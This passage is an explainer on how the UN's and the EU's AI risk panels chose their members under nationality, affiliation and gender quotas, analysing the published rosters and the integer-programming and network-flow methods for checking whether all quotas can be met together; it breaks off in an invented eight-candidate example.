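# Selecting the Members of an International AI Risk Panel under Diversity Quotas

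## What AI risk panels are and how their members have been chosen

An AI risk panel is a group of experts whom governments or an international organisation appoint to judge what artificial intelligence can do, what harm it may cause, and how good the evidence is. Most such panels report on research or advise a regulator, and do not make rules. Each member should know the subject, and the members together should be balanced well enough by nationality, region, gender and employer for countries with opposed interests to accept what they write. Choosing a panel is difficult mostly because assessors can judge expertise one person at a time but can judge balance only for the whole group.

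### Three panels and who appoints them

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest mandate. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, representing no government or employer. Their main task is to write an annual summary report of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they may add shorter briefs on single themes. The mandate excludes military uses of AI. In March 2026 the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), less than five months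 after its members were appointed. Bengio told delegates in June that the first full annual report is due in 2027 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

The European Union's Scientific Panel has a narrower brief with more direct consequences. Its legal basis is Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its sixty members serve renewable two-year terms and support national authorities and the AI Office, the enforcement unit inside the European Commission. They work on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind the well-known chatbots. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists their duties, which include advising on which models to class as carrying systemic risk and alerting the AI Office when they see such a risk arising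 across the EU. Their advice can therefore affect what a particular company has to do, which helps explain why the Commission bars anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one.

The European Commission chooses the panel's members itself, without a vote by any assembly. It set the number at sixty after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It opened applications on 16 June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), closed them on 14 September, and announced the result on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

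The Expert Advisory Panel, which advises Bengio on the International AI Safety Report, is chosen differently. The British government commissioned the report around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and asked Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the panel consists of nominees from thirty countries, including Britain, and representatives of the EU, the UN and the OECD. Each government names its own person, so the panel is geographically diverse by design. But no one compares all the possible members, and no one can balance gender or discipline across the panel unless the governments coordinate. Only the UN and the EU face the full selection problem, in which they must choose one list from many applicants under rules about the list as a whole.

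### How the UN chose its forty members

Governments argued over who should choose the panel's members. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts, and the richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. A March 2025 draft split the work between an advisory committee of forty, elected by the General Assembly, and a committee of twenty experts, appointed by the Secretary-General. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested turning the advisory committee into a council of forty member states that would approve a slate of experts with no current ties to industry or government.

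The Assembly adopted neither design and in August settled on a single body of forty members. The Secretary-General would recommend candidates after an open call, and the Assembly would appoint them. The Secretary-General would also give "due consideration" to nominations from governments, but that phrase sets no measurable requirement.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the call for candidates on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. It sought expertise in fields ranging from machine learning methods and uses of AI in health and agriculture to ethics, law and public policy. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to disclose conflicts of interest, fill in an online form and email a CV of at most three pages. Applicants who submitted only the form or only the CV were disqualified. UN employees were not eligible, and panel members are unpaid. The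 United Nations received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ* on the panel.

Three organisations then reviewed the applicants: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology; UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture; and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this review independent in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. It may well have been independent of governments and companies, but it was not independent of the UN, since all three organisations belong to the UN system. They also supply the panel's secretariat, as Guterres announced on 4 February 2026 in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*.

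Guterres sent the Assembly the list of forty the same day. This was 96 days after the deadline, so the reviewers had to get through about 27 applications a day, including weekends and holidays. At that pace, they can have done little more than read the form and CV of most applicants.

The UN describes a two-step review. Reviewers first assessed every candidate on "merit-based criteria of outstanding expertise". The forty were then selected in a second assessment that considered expertise again, along with the mix of disciplines, geographical and gender balance, the inclusion of developing countries, and nominations from governments. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, gave journalists a similar account, reported in UN News' *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* (2026), in which the criteria were recognised expertise in AI, with geography and gender also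 considered.

The Assembly took up the list on 12 February and held a recorded vote at the request of the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, alleging a possible conflict of interest. Delegates were voting on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against that expert alone. The Assembly formally appointed the members, but the Secretary-General's office and the three reviewing organisations had already selected them. Complaints about conflicts of interest have continued since the vote. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline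 Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, raised members' links to funders of AI companies.

### The complaint about transparency

Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, objected mostly to the panel's existence. She called it "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), she also said that the Trump administration was concerned about "the non-transparent way" the panel was chosen. The article gives no detail on what the US thought the UN had kept hidden. The UN's own summary of the meeting covers the charge of overreach at some length but omits the one about transparency.

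Most replies from the floor did not address this criticism. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said the group had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection. The statement (Group of 77, 2026) credited Guterres with efforts towards broad geographical representation and regretted that anyone had called a vote, but it did not say that the process had been transparent. Mexico's delegate came closer to defending the procedure, citing the "profound sense of reflection and diligence" behind it. Guterres's statement on the appointments mentioned the 2,600 candidates and the three reviewing organisations. None of these statements explains why one applicant was chosen over another.

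The complaint could still be right, even though it came from a government that rejected the panel outright and would probably not have voted yes on a fuller record. But the UN has published the criteria, the fields of expertise, the numbers of applications and countries, and the names of the reviewing organisations and the forty members. An open call with stated criteria is also much more open than the private nominations that fill the Safety Report's panel.

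The open call, the FAQ and the Secretary-General's statements do not give a scoring scale, the weights of the criteria, or the number of applicants who passed the first step. They also do not break down the applicants by region or gender, although the FAQ describes the pool as having "a broad geographic spread". Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether, or how much, the balance rules changed the list.

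The Commission has done no better on this point. It listed eight areas of expertise in great detail and promised to post its sixty members' CVs and declarations of interests online. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that the Commission published the full list of names along with the appointments. But its call for applicants includes no points or weights, and its announcement of the result does not give the number of applicants.

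Some of this reticence is reasonable. A named, rejected applicant's score is personal data, and publishing it would put good people off applying. An anonymous table listing each eligible applicant's score, region, gender and type of employer would avoid most of the harm, though a lone applicant from a small country might still be recognisable. Neither body has released anything like it.

### The selection job in plain terms

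The *panel* is the group selected, and its size, *k*, is 40 at the UN and 60 in the EU. The *pool* is the set of eligible candidates from whom the selectors choose, and its size is *n*. The UN's figure of 2,600 counts applications, so its pool was smaller by the number of applicants who were ineligible because they left out a CV or worked for the UN.

An *attribute* is a recorded trait of a candidate that a rule can apply to, such as nationality, region, gender or affiliation (the person's institution or company). A *quota* sets a minimum (a *floor*) or maximum (a *cap*) on the number of panel members who share one value of an attribute. The UN's rule that no more than two members may have the same nationality is a cap. A quota is *hard* if the selectors may not break it, and *soft* if they may miss it by accepting a penalty or under a stated condition. The Commission's promise to seek gender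 balance "to the extent possible" is a soft quota.

A *merit score* is a number that assessors give each candidate to rate their expertise. It reduces a career to one number, and assessors will disagree about that number, but without some such measure "the best panel within the rules" has no definite meaning. A *feasible panel* is one of the right size that meets every hard quota. Forty mediocre applicants may form a feasible panel, and the forty with the highest scores may break several quotas.

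Selectors can choose among the feasible panels by score, by lot or by vote. Under selection by score, they take the feasible panel whose members have the highest total merit score. Under selection by lot, they draw a feasible panel at random, using a procedure that fixes each candidate's chance of selection in advance. Under selection by vote, nominators or fellow experts mark ballots, and a counting rule turns the ballots into a panel that meets the quotas. The UN's method was closest to selection by score, but it relied on reviewers' judgement instead of a published total.

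Selectors who check quotas one at a time can miss that no panel meets all of them. Suppose a panel has two seats and must include at least one woman, at least one member from Africa, and at least one from civil society. The pool consists of a woman from a European university, a man from an African university, and a man from an Asian charity. Each quota can be met on its own, and any two can be met together, but no pair of candidates meets all three.

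If a fourth candidate, a woman from an African university, joins the pool, she and the man from the charity make a feasible panel. The pool already had a woman and an African, but she adds the combination of the two. Totals for a pool, such as the UN's 140 countries, don't include combinations, so they cannot show whether a set of quotas leaves the selectors a wide choice, a narrow one or none. Nobody could find this out by listing every possible panel, because 2,600 people can form about 3.6 × 10^88 different groups of forty.

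## Turning the mandate into numerical quotas

Software can search that many groups, but only after someone has turned the diplomats' and lawyers' wording into numerical rules. The usual starting point is a table with one row for each candidate and one column for each description the rules mention, such as "Kenyan", "woman" or "works at Princeton". A cell holds 1 if the description fits the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. A proposed panel is one more column, x, where x_i is 1 if candidate i gets a seat and 0 otherwise. The panel has the right size if the entries of x add up to k.

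The number of Kenyans on a proposed panel is found by multiplying the "Kenyan" column by x, row by row, and adding up the results. Caps and floors are limits on such sums. The hard part is deciding which columns to use and what the limits are, and the UN and EU rules leave much of that undecided.

### From legal wording to limits

The UN has the simplest rule. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to recommend forty people with "no more than two selected candidates of the same nationality or affiliation". The natural reading is that this sets two separate caps:

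- for every country c, the sum of x_i over the nationals of c is at most 2;
- for every institution a, the sum of x_i over the people affiliated with a is at most 2.

Because the applicants come from more than 140 countries, the first line represents more than 140 limits, but a limit can affect the selection only if at least three applicants share that nationality. The bar on UN employees is a cap of zero, and the easiest way to apply it is to remove them from the pool.

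Another UN rule requires the members to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, so the panel needs at least one member from each kind of country. The Assembly attached no list of developing countries, so a selector would have to decide how to classify Singapore, which is very rich but belongs to the Group of 77.

The EU's rule on nationality is harder to encode. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the Commission to appoint at least one and no more than three nationals of each of thirty countries. These are the EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which share the EU's single market as members of the European Economic Area (EEA). The rule applies only if the country has an applicant who meets the criteria in the call and the panel can still cover the relevant areas of expertise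 well enough.

Under the first condition, the floor for a country is 1 if the pool contains an eligible national of that country and 0 if it doesn't. Eligibility requires a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and independence from AI providers. The second condition can't be expressed as a number until someone decides how much coverage is enough. In its call, the European Commission asked each applicant to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. A selector could, for example, require four members in each area and let that requirement override the country floors whenever the two conflict. The Commission has not published such a minimum.

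It isn't clear that the cap of three is absolute. The article puts the floor and the cap in one sentence, followed by the two conditions. Read literally, the conditions apply to both limits, so the Commission could appoint a fourth German to fill a gap in cybersecurity. But the Commission wrote in the preamble that there should be no more than three "in any event". A preamble can help interpret an EU regulation but cannot override its articles, so the stricter reading rests on the weaker text, though the Commission followed it anyway. The Commission describes the rule for the finished panel as "at most 3 nationals from each country", which is also broader than the regulation, because the article applies the cap only to nationals of the thirty countries and would allow twelve Americans.

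At most 12 of the panel's 60 members can come from outside the thirty countries, because nationals of those countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 members. The European Commission misstated this rule when it opened applications, saying that 80 per cent of the experts must come from "the EU or EFTA Member States". EFTA, the European Free Trade Association, consists of the three EEA countries above and Switzerland. Under the announcement's wording, Swiss experts would therefore count towards the four-fifths, but under the regulation they fall within the cap of 12.

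The Commission gave itself one concrete instruction on gender, which is that it must prefer the under-represented gender when choosing between two equally qualified candidates. The rule does not set totals for either gender, so a panel with five women could comply. Its effect depends on how finely the assessors score. If two candidates average 84.3 and 84.1 on a hundred-point scale, they are not equal and the rule does not apply, but if the scores are rounded to whole numbers, they tie and gender decides. On a five-point scale, ties would be very common, and the rule could settle a large part of the list. Since the Commission published no scale, outsiders can't tell how many seats the rule decided.

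Software would apply a tie-break last. It would find the highest total score any feasible panel can reach, then choose the panel with that score that is closest to an even split. This goes a little further than the Commission's text, which covers comparisons between two people rather than two panels.

The UN's phrase "geographical and gender balance" gives a programmer the least guidance. A selector might read gender balance as twenty women and twenty men, or as at least sixteen (40 per cent) of each. Geographical balance has no obvious default. The vagueness is defensible, because the negotiators could not see the pool when they wrote the text, and a number that looks modest on paper may be out of reach or may push out much stronger candidates. It is also easier to get 193 governments to agree on a word than on a figure. But without a figure, nobody can show whether the Secretary-General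 met the aim. He could have removed most of the difficulty by announcing a range in the open call, after the Assembly had finished negotiating and before anyone knew who would apply, but the call only repeated the Assembly's phrase.

### How the UN's cap changed in twelve weeks

The only firm number in the UN text was added late and changed twice. According to the timeline on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, governments had held five readings of the original draft and three of its first revision by the end of May 2025. The second revision, which the UN General Assembly received on 4 June, had no numerical cap on any group. It called for expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance, with due consideration for nominations from governments and others.

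Three weeks later, on 24 June, the third revision before the UN General Assembly proposed a cap of two members "of the same nationality", along with the bar on UN employees. The fourth revision, of 17 July, changed "nationality" to "affiliation", which removed the cap on nationality. It also replaced the reference to nominations by governments with a request to take account of candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development".

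In principle, the whole panel could have come from a single university with staff from twenty countries under the June wording of the cap, or from twenty universities in a single country under the July wording.

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain who were running the talks, called the July text the final draft in *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*. They placed it under a silence procedure, so it would stand unless a government objected before one o'clock the next afternoon. The resolution that the Assembly adopted on 26 August differs from that draft. It has both caps, joined by "or", and restores the due consideration for governments' nominations.

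None of the drafts records who asked for what. The return of government nominations fits Oweke's account of the talks, in which developing countries wanted more say over candidates. A nationality cap would also appeal to any government that feared a panel full of Americans, but that is a guess.

### The UN's forty members by nationality and region

The United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*, gives one country for each member, so anyone can use it to check the nationality cap. The 40 members have 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each.

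With forty seats, a cap of two members per nationality requires only twenty nationalities, and the list is spread far more widely than that. The EU's 27 member states could have filled every seat without breaking the cap. The Secretary-General seems to have aimed for about one member per country, with exceptions for three. India, Japan, France and Britain have one member each.

The list has no entry for gender, but the United Nations FAQ gives the totals as 19 women and 21 men, one woman short of parity and well above a 40 per cent floor.

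The UN's regional groups are the obvious yardstick for geography. Governments formed them to share out seats fairly in UN bodies, according to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*. The table below compares the panel with the seats each group would get if seats were proportional to its number of states, using the current membership in the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*.

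| Regional group | Member states | Seats in proportion to states | Panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 11.2 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 11.2 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 6.8 | 4 |
| Western Europe and Others | 29 | 6.0 | 15 |

By this measure Western Europe and Others has two and a half times its share, and every other group falls short. The group includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but three other countries with nationals on the panel are harder to place. Türkiye takes part in both this group and the Asia-Pacific group, but counts as a member of this one in elections. Israel is in the Middle East but has been a member since 2000. The United States belongs to no group and attends this one as an observer, but the UN treats it as a member when states vote for seats. If a selector put Türkiye and Israel in Asia, Western Europe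 and Others would have 13 panel members and Asia-Pacific 12, instead of the 15 and 10 in the table.

Seats could also be allocated by measures other than the number of states. Allocating them by population would give Asia-Pacific more than half the panel, since it contains both India and China. Allocating them by published AI research would presumably leave Africa with very few. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Guterres called the members "geographically diverse and gender-balanced". The panel is gender-balanced under almost any reading, and with 37 nationalities it is fair to call it geographically diverse. Whether it is also geographically balanced, the Assembly's term, depends on whether seats are compared with states, population or research output, and the Assembly never chose a measure.

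### Nationality or workplace

All those figures go by nationality, and counting members by where they work gives a rather different panel. Eight of the forty hold posts at American universities, but only two of them, Vipin Kumar at Minnesota and Martha Palmer at Colorado, are listed as Americans. The other six are Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal) and Aleksandra Korolova (Latvia) at Princeton, Hoda Heidari (Iran) at Carnegie Mellon, Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis) at Washington University in St. Louis, Maria Ressa (Philippines) at Columbia and Silvio Savarese (Italy) at Stanford. By nationality, these eight people represent all five UN regional groups.

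Eight is also a conservative count. Tuka Alhanai works at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi. Three more members work for American companies or their subsidiaries: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft's lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind in Paris, and Maximilian Nickel at Meta.

By nationality, 15 members belong to Western Europe and Others. By workplace, at least 21 do, counting Nickel, whose entry names no city. The six additional members are Dieng, Heidari, Korolova, Ottley, Mennatallah El-Assady (an Egyptian at ETH Zurich) and Rita Orji (a Nigerian at Dalhousie University in Canada). The total rises to 23 if it includes Ressa and Tegawendé Bissyandé, a Burkinabè who also holds a chair in Luxembourg, since both work inside and outside the region. Of the eight Africans on the panel, four are professors at universities in Europe or North America.

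There is a good case for counting members by nationality rather than workplace. A passport is easy to verify and does not change with each new job, and governments tend to regard their nationals abroad as their own. Counting by workplace would also penalise people for emigrating, and a computer scientist from a country of fifty thousand people, like Saint Kitts and Nevis, may have little choice but to leave. However, members from many countries are wanted partly because they know how AI is being used there, in which languages and on what infrastructure. A Senegalese researcher who has spent fifteen years in New Jersey may know less about AI use in Senegal than a foreigner who runs a lab in Dakar. Workplace also matters because a member's employer and the government of the country where they live can put pressure on them.

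The UN's affiliation cap does little to address these worries because it limits each institution separately. The eight members at American universities are spread over seven institutions, so none has more than two. Limiting the number who work in any one country would require a third cap, based on the country of the institution. A cap of five would have excluded three of the eight. Selectors could record both attributes and limit both, but each additional limit makes it less likely that any panel meets them all.

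### The EU's sixty members

The EU roster also lists one country after each name. A recount gives 49 nationals of the thirty countries and 11 others. All 27 member states are represented, as are Iceland and Norway. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three members, the maximum allowed. Six more countries have two members and the rest have one. Of the 11 others, two each are from Canada, Britain and the United States, and one each is from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

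The four-fifths rule reserves at least 48 seats for thirty countries. The panel has 49 members from those countries, so the Commission could have taken only one more outsider. The looser wording of the announcement would also count the Swiss member, Vincent Lenders, making the European total 50, but the panel meets the rule either way. Seven countries reached the cap, compared with only three at the UN, which suggests that the EU's limits constrained the choice more, as one would expect with so many seats reserved for so few countries.

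Liechtenstein has no member on the panel. The Commission could leave it out if no eligible person applied, which is quite plausible for a country of about 40,000 people, or if including a Liechtensteiner would have compromised the panel's coverage of expertise. It has not said which reason applied. Outsiders can check a cap or a share from the list of names and nationalities, but to check a conditional floor they also need to know who applied, and to check a tie-break they need the scores as well. The Commission says it preferred the under-represented gender among equal candidates, but it has not published the gender totals, so readers can only guess them from the sixty names.

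Here too, some members work outside their country of nationality. According to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced*, three of the sixty work at a single research centre there: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the members nominated as chair, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. The roster lists them as Irish, Italian and Spanish, so all three count towards the four-fifths, although Britain is outside the EU. The UN's rule would have kept one of them off, but the EU does not limit how many members can share an affiliation. Portugal's only member, Claudio Mayrink Verdun, is listed with a Harvard affiliation in a 2026 study of AI risks. If the Commission had counted by workplace and placed these four outside the EU, the European total would have fallen from 49 to 45, below the floor, unless at least three of the eleven members not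 in that total work in the EU.

### Two passports, two jobs

Both rosters list one country for each member, but many academics have two nationalities. Neither the Assembly's resolution nor the Commission's article on composition has a rule for counting dual nationals, and the method can change who is eligible for a seat. For example, when the panel already has three French members and two Italians, a candidate with French and Italian passports would put France over its cap if counted under both nationalities, but would be eligible if counted only under a declared Italian nationality.

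Counting dual nationals under every nationality makes caps stricter but floors easier to meet. Someone with Maltese and Cypriot passports would satisfy two floors with one seat, freeing a seat for somebody else. The strictest convention is therefore to count dual nationals under every nationality for caps but only one for floors. The most lenient is to let applicants declare whichever nationality they like, so they can choose strategically. In the table, counting a dual national under both nationalities puts a 1 in two columns of the same row, while a single declaration puts a 1 in only one column.

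Affiliations are even harder to count, since more people have several. Yoshua Bengio's entry on the UN list gives a university, a research institute and a non-profit. Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce as well as a Stanford professor, and Johanna Pirker teaches in both Munich and Graz. Two institutions on the list, Princeton and ETH Zurich, are at the cap of two members. The entries for Princeton's two members give no other employer. ETH's two are El-Assady and Bernhard Schölkopf, who also helped found the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. If every affiliation counts, a third candidate from ETH is ineligible. If only the main one counts, and Schölkopf's is the Max Planck Institute, ETH has a place left.

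The resolution doesn't define an affiliation, so selectors also have to decide whether a campus in Abu Dhabi is the same affiliation as the New York university that runs it, and whether Google DeepMind is the same as Google. One workable rule would be to count every organisation that pays the candidate and to treat a subsidiary as part of its parent. This would probably be stricter than the UN intended, but selectors could apply it without arguing over each case.

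### How far the pool can differ from the panel

A quota that is easy to meet in one candidate pool may be very demanding in another, so encoding the rules is not enough. Neither the UN nor the Commission has published a regional breakdown of its candidate pool, so the nearest substitute is a survey of the field. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) conducted a Delphi study, asking 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds and showing them one another's answers between rounds. Participants needed two years' work on AI risk or governance, or three substantive research contributions.

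The study gives a region for 211 of the 272 people in its sample. North America accounts for 43.1 per cent of those 211, Europe 36.0, Asia 8.1, Oceania 7.1, the Middle East 2.8, Latin America and the Caribbean 1.4, and Africa 0.9 (two people). Women are 26 per cent of the sample and men 68 per cent.

A panel of forty with the same make-up as the 272 experts would have about seventeen North Americans, fourteen Europeans, and most likely no Africans. The UN's actual panel has three North Americans, counting Mexico as Latin American, and eight Africans. The 272 experts come from 37 countries, the same as the number of nationalities among the UN panel's forty members.

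The sample is not a census of the world's AI risk experts. The researchers looked for geographic variety, but they recruited largely through conference lists, publications, referrals and nominations by existing participants, all of which tend to reach the same circles. The sample has almost as many experts from Oceania as from Asia, surely because several of the lead researchers work at the University of Queensland in Australia. If region here means where a person works, some of the North Americans will be nationals of countries in the study's other regions, as are six of the eight UN panel members at American universities. The UN's call also included people who apply AI to health or agriculture, so its pool was almost certainly more varied. Still, the study and the panels drew on overlapping circles. The study's long author list includes Korolova from the UN panel and four members of the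 EU's: Tom David, Mayrink Verdun, Nicolas Moës and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

If the UN's 2,600 applicants had been distributed by region like the 211, about 25 would have been African and about 1,120 North American. Filling eight seats with Africans would mean taking about one applicant in three, while filling three with North Americans would mean taking one in about 370. A selector could always obey a cap on North Americans, because there would be hundreds of other applicants to choose from. A floor of eight Africans would be harder to meet, because at least eight of the 25 would have to be good enough and willing to serve. This is a reason to make caps strict and floors conditional, as the Commission did. Eligibility rules, such as the bar on UN employees or the EU's bar on contracts with AI providers, would reduce the 25 further.

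## Checking whether all the quotas can be met together

After setting every floor and cap, selectors still don't know whether any panel drawn from their pool can meet them all. They should check this before comparing candidates' merit. If no panel can, they will have to change the rules or the pool, which is much easier to do fairly while nobody knows which candidates would gain.

### The question as an integer linear programme

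Finding a feasible panel means filling in the column x from the previous section, which has one variable for each candidate, 1 for a seat and 0 for none. The variables must add up to k, and for every attribute value, the variables of the candidates who have it must add up to at least the floor and at most the cap. A value without a floor has a floor of 0, and a value without a cap has a cap of k. This is an integer linear programme, "integer" because the variables must be whole numbers and "linear" because the limits only involve adding them up. Standard software called a solver either returns a panel or proves that there isn't one. The solver can also look for the feasible panel with the highest total merit score, but checking feasibility doesn't require scores.

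The same set-up appears in work on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers draw ordinary people by lot to debate a public question. The attributes there are characteristics such as gender, education and neighbourhood instead of nationality and employer (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026, *Maximally Random Sortition*).

### One attribute, or several nested ones

If the rules concern only nationality, three conditions determine whether a panel of k members can meet them all. Each country needs at least as many eligible candidates as its floor. The floors must add up to no more than k. The seats open to each country (its cap or its number of candidates, whichever is smaller) must add up to at least k. If all three conditions hold, the selectors can fill the floors and then add people from any country still below its cap until the panel is full.

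Quotas on nested attributes are nearly as easy to check. For example, each country lies in one region, so a selector can work out what is possible within each region and then combine the results. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (2017) gives a fast method for nested groups in general.

The EU's nationality rules are nested in this way because the thirty countries with floors together form the group that must hold at least four-fifths of the 60 seats, or 48. The floors fill 30 seats. The caps of three per country would allow up to 90, more than enough to fill the 48 reserved seats. Nationals of other countries can hold between 0 and 12 seats.

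The country quotas can therefore be met together if enough people apply. If all thirty countries have an eligible applicant, it is enough for nine of them to have three, since 9 × 3 + 21 × 1 = 48, and outsiders can fill the other twelve seats. If no outsider qualified, it would be enough for fifteen countries to have three applicants each and the rest to have one. The Commission ended up with 49 members from 29 of the countries.

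Slightly different numbers would have left much less room. A minimum of two members per country would fill all sixty seats, leaving none for anyone else. The European Commission's regulation also sets sixty only as a maximum and lets the Commission choose a smaller number for each term, but a panel of fewer than thirty could not include a member from every country.

### Two attributes

When quotas cover two unrelated attributes, they must be checked together, because each person counts toward both. The UN allows at most two members per nationality and two per affiliation. If the Secretary-General had also required at least eight Africans, a pool containing 25 eligible Africans from 25 countries might still not be enough. If all 25 worked at the same three universities, only six could be selected under the affiliation cap.

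Computer scientists solve this kind of problem by modeling it as water flowing through a network of pipes. A source feeds a junction for each nationality through a pipe whose minimum and maximum flow are that country's floor and cap. Each candidate is a pipe that carries at most one unit from the junction for their nationality to the junction for their institution. A pipe runs from each institution's junction to a drain, with the institution's floor and cap as its minimum and maximum flow. A region can have its own junction between the source and its countries.

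A feasible panel is then a flow of exactly k units, with seats for the candidates whose pipes carry water. Well-known algorithms quickly find such a flow, even with thousands of candidates, or find the bottleneck that prevents it, like the three universities above. A theorem about networks guarantees that if any flow fits a set of whole-number limits, then so does one with a whole number of units in every pipe, so the method never gives a candidate a fraction of a seat.

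It has two conditions. Each candidate must have one nationality and one affiliation, so the selectors would have to pick one of Yoshua Bengio's three institutions. The quotas must also be simple minimums and maximums. A rule allowing either no company members or at least two, so that no industry member is isolated, would break this condition. According to *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints*, if rules can allow any chosen set of numbers, checking whether all the quotas can be met together is computationally hard with only two attributes, even if no attribute value has more than three candidates.

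### Three or more

The pipe method generally does not work when there is a third attribute, such as gender. The problem is then NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The proof turns a problem already known to be hard, exact 3-cover, into a problem of selecting a panel. In exact 3-cover, the task is to choose from a list of triples of objects so that every object appears in exactly one chosen triple. Lang and Skowron (2015), in *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation*, make each triple a candidate and each object a yes-or-no attribute, which a candidate has if the object is in its triple. They require exactly one panel member with each attribute. Such a panel exists exactly when an exact cover does, so a fast test for whether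 the panel exists would also be a fast test for exact cover.

That version needs three attributes for every seat, which no real panel has. But de Azevedo and Gölz note that three attributes in total are enough. For example, a panel of twenty might need exactly one member from each of twenty countries, one from each of twenty disciplines and one from each of twenty employers. Each candidate is a triple of country, discipline and employer, and the selector has to find twenty triples that together cover all sixty countries, disciplines and employers.

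Lang and Skowron also state that the question becomes easy once the number of attributes is fixed, however many values each one has. That can't be right as stated, because the question is already hard with three attributes. Their argument does work if each attribute also has only a few values, which is true of gender but not of nationality.

Other kinds of rule cause the same difficulty. Ianovski (2020), in *Electing a committee with dominance constraints*, proves hardness even when each rule only requires at least one of two particular candidates to sit on the panel. Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Committee Elections with Candidate Attribute Constraints*, study if-then rules, such as "if anyone on the panel works for an AI company, someone must come from civil society". Choosing the best panel under such rules is easy when each candidate has only one attribute and each attribute appears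 only once in the rules. If either condition fails, the problem is NP-hard in general. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proves that, when members drop out, finding replacements who restore the quotas is also NP-hard.

### Why real panels are usually manageable

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, but a secretariat faces one case of moderate size, with many interchangeable candidates. If the rules concern two genders, five regions and four kinds of employer, there are only forty types of candidate. The programme then needs forty whole-number variables, one for how many of each type to seat, instead of 2,600 yes-or-no variables. Nationality caps make this simplification inexact, but with a limit of two seats per country and applicants from more than 140 countries, most of those caps have little effect.

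The best evidence comes from citizens' assemblies. De Azevedo and Gölz went further than finding one feasible panel and tried to draw at random from all of them with equal probability, which they do by counting panels. The number of ways to complete a partly built panel is the number that include the next candidate plus the number that leave that candidate out. Applied directly to a panel of about thirty with twenty quotas, this would take something like 3 × 10^29 steps. By treating identical people together and going through the pool one district at a time, among other shortcuts, they drew evenly from the feasible panels in 78 of 86 real cases. The eight failures had unusually many quotas.

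These were real lotteries, so the organisers had presumably already dropped any quota that no panel could meet. A list of rules taken directly from a diplomatic negotiation might be harder to satisfy. But a typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, and the UN's text would produce fewer under most readings, not counting its caps on each nationality and institution.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) offers a case closer to AI, selecting a representative group of the people whose ratings help train a language model. The paper set quotas on seven attributes to match the US population, allowed each quota a margin of a tenth of its target, and found a panel of 145 that met them all. The largest gap between the panel and the population was 4.4 percentage points. The margin matters because exact targets are far more likely to clash, as a much smaller pool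 shows.

### Eight candidates and three quotas

The eight invented candidates below fall into four types, A to D, with two people in each type. "North" and "South" stand for richer and poorer countries.

| Candidate | Gender | Region | Employer | Merit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | woman | North | university | 95 |
| A2 | woman | North | university | 90 |
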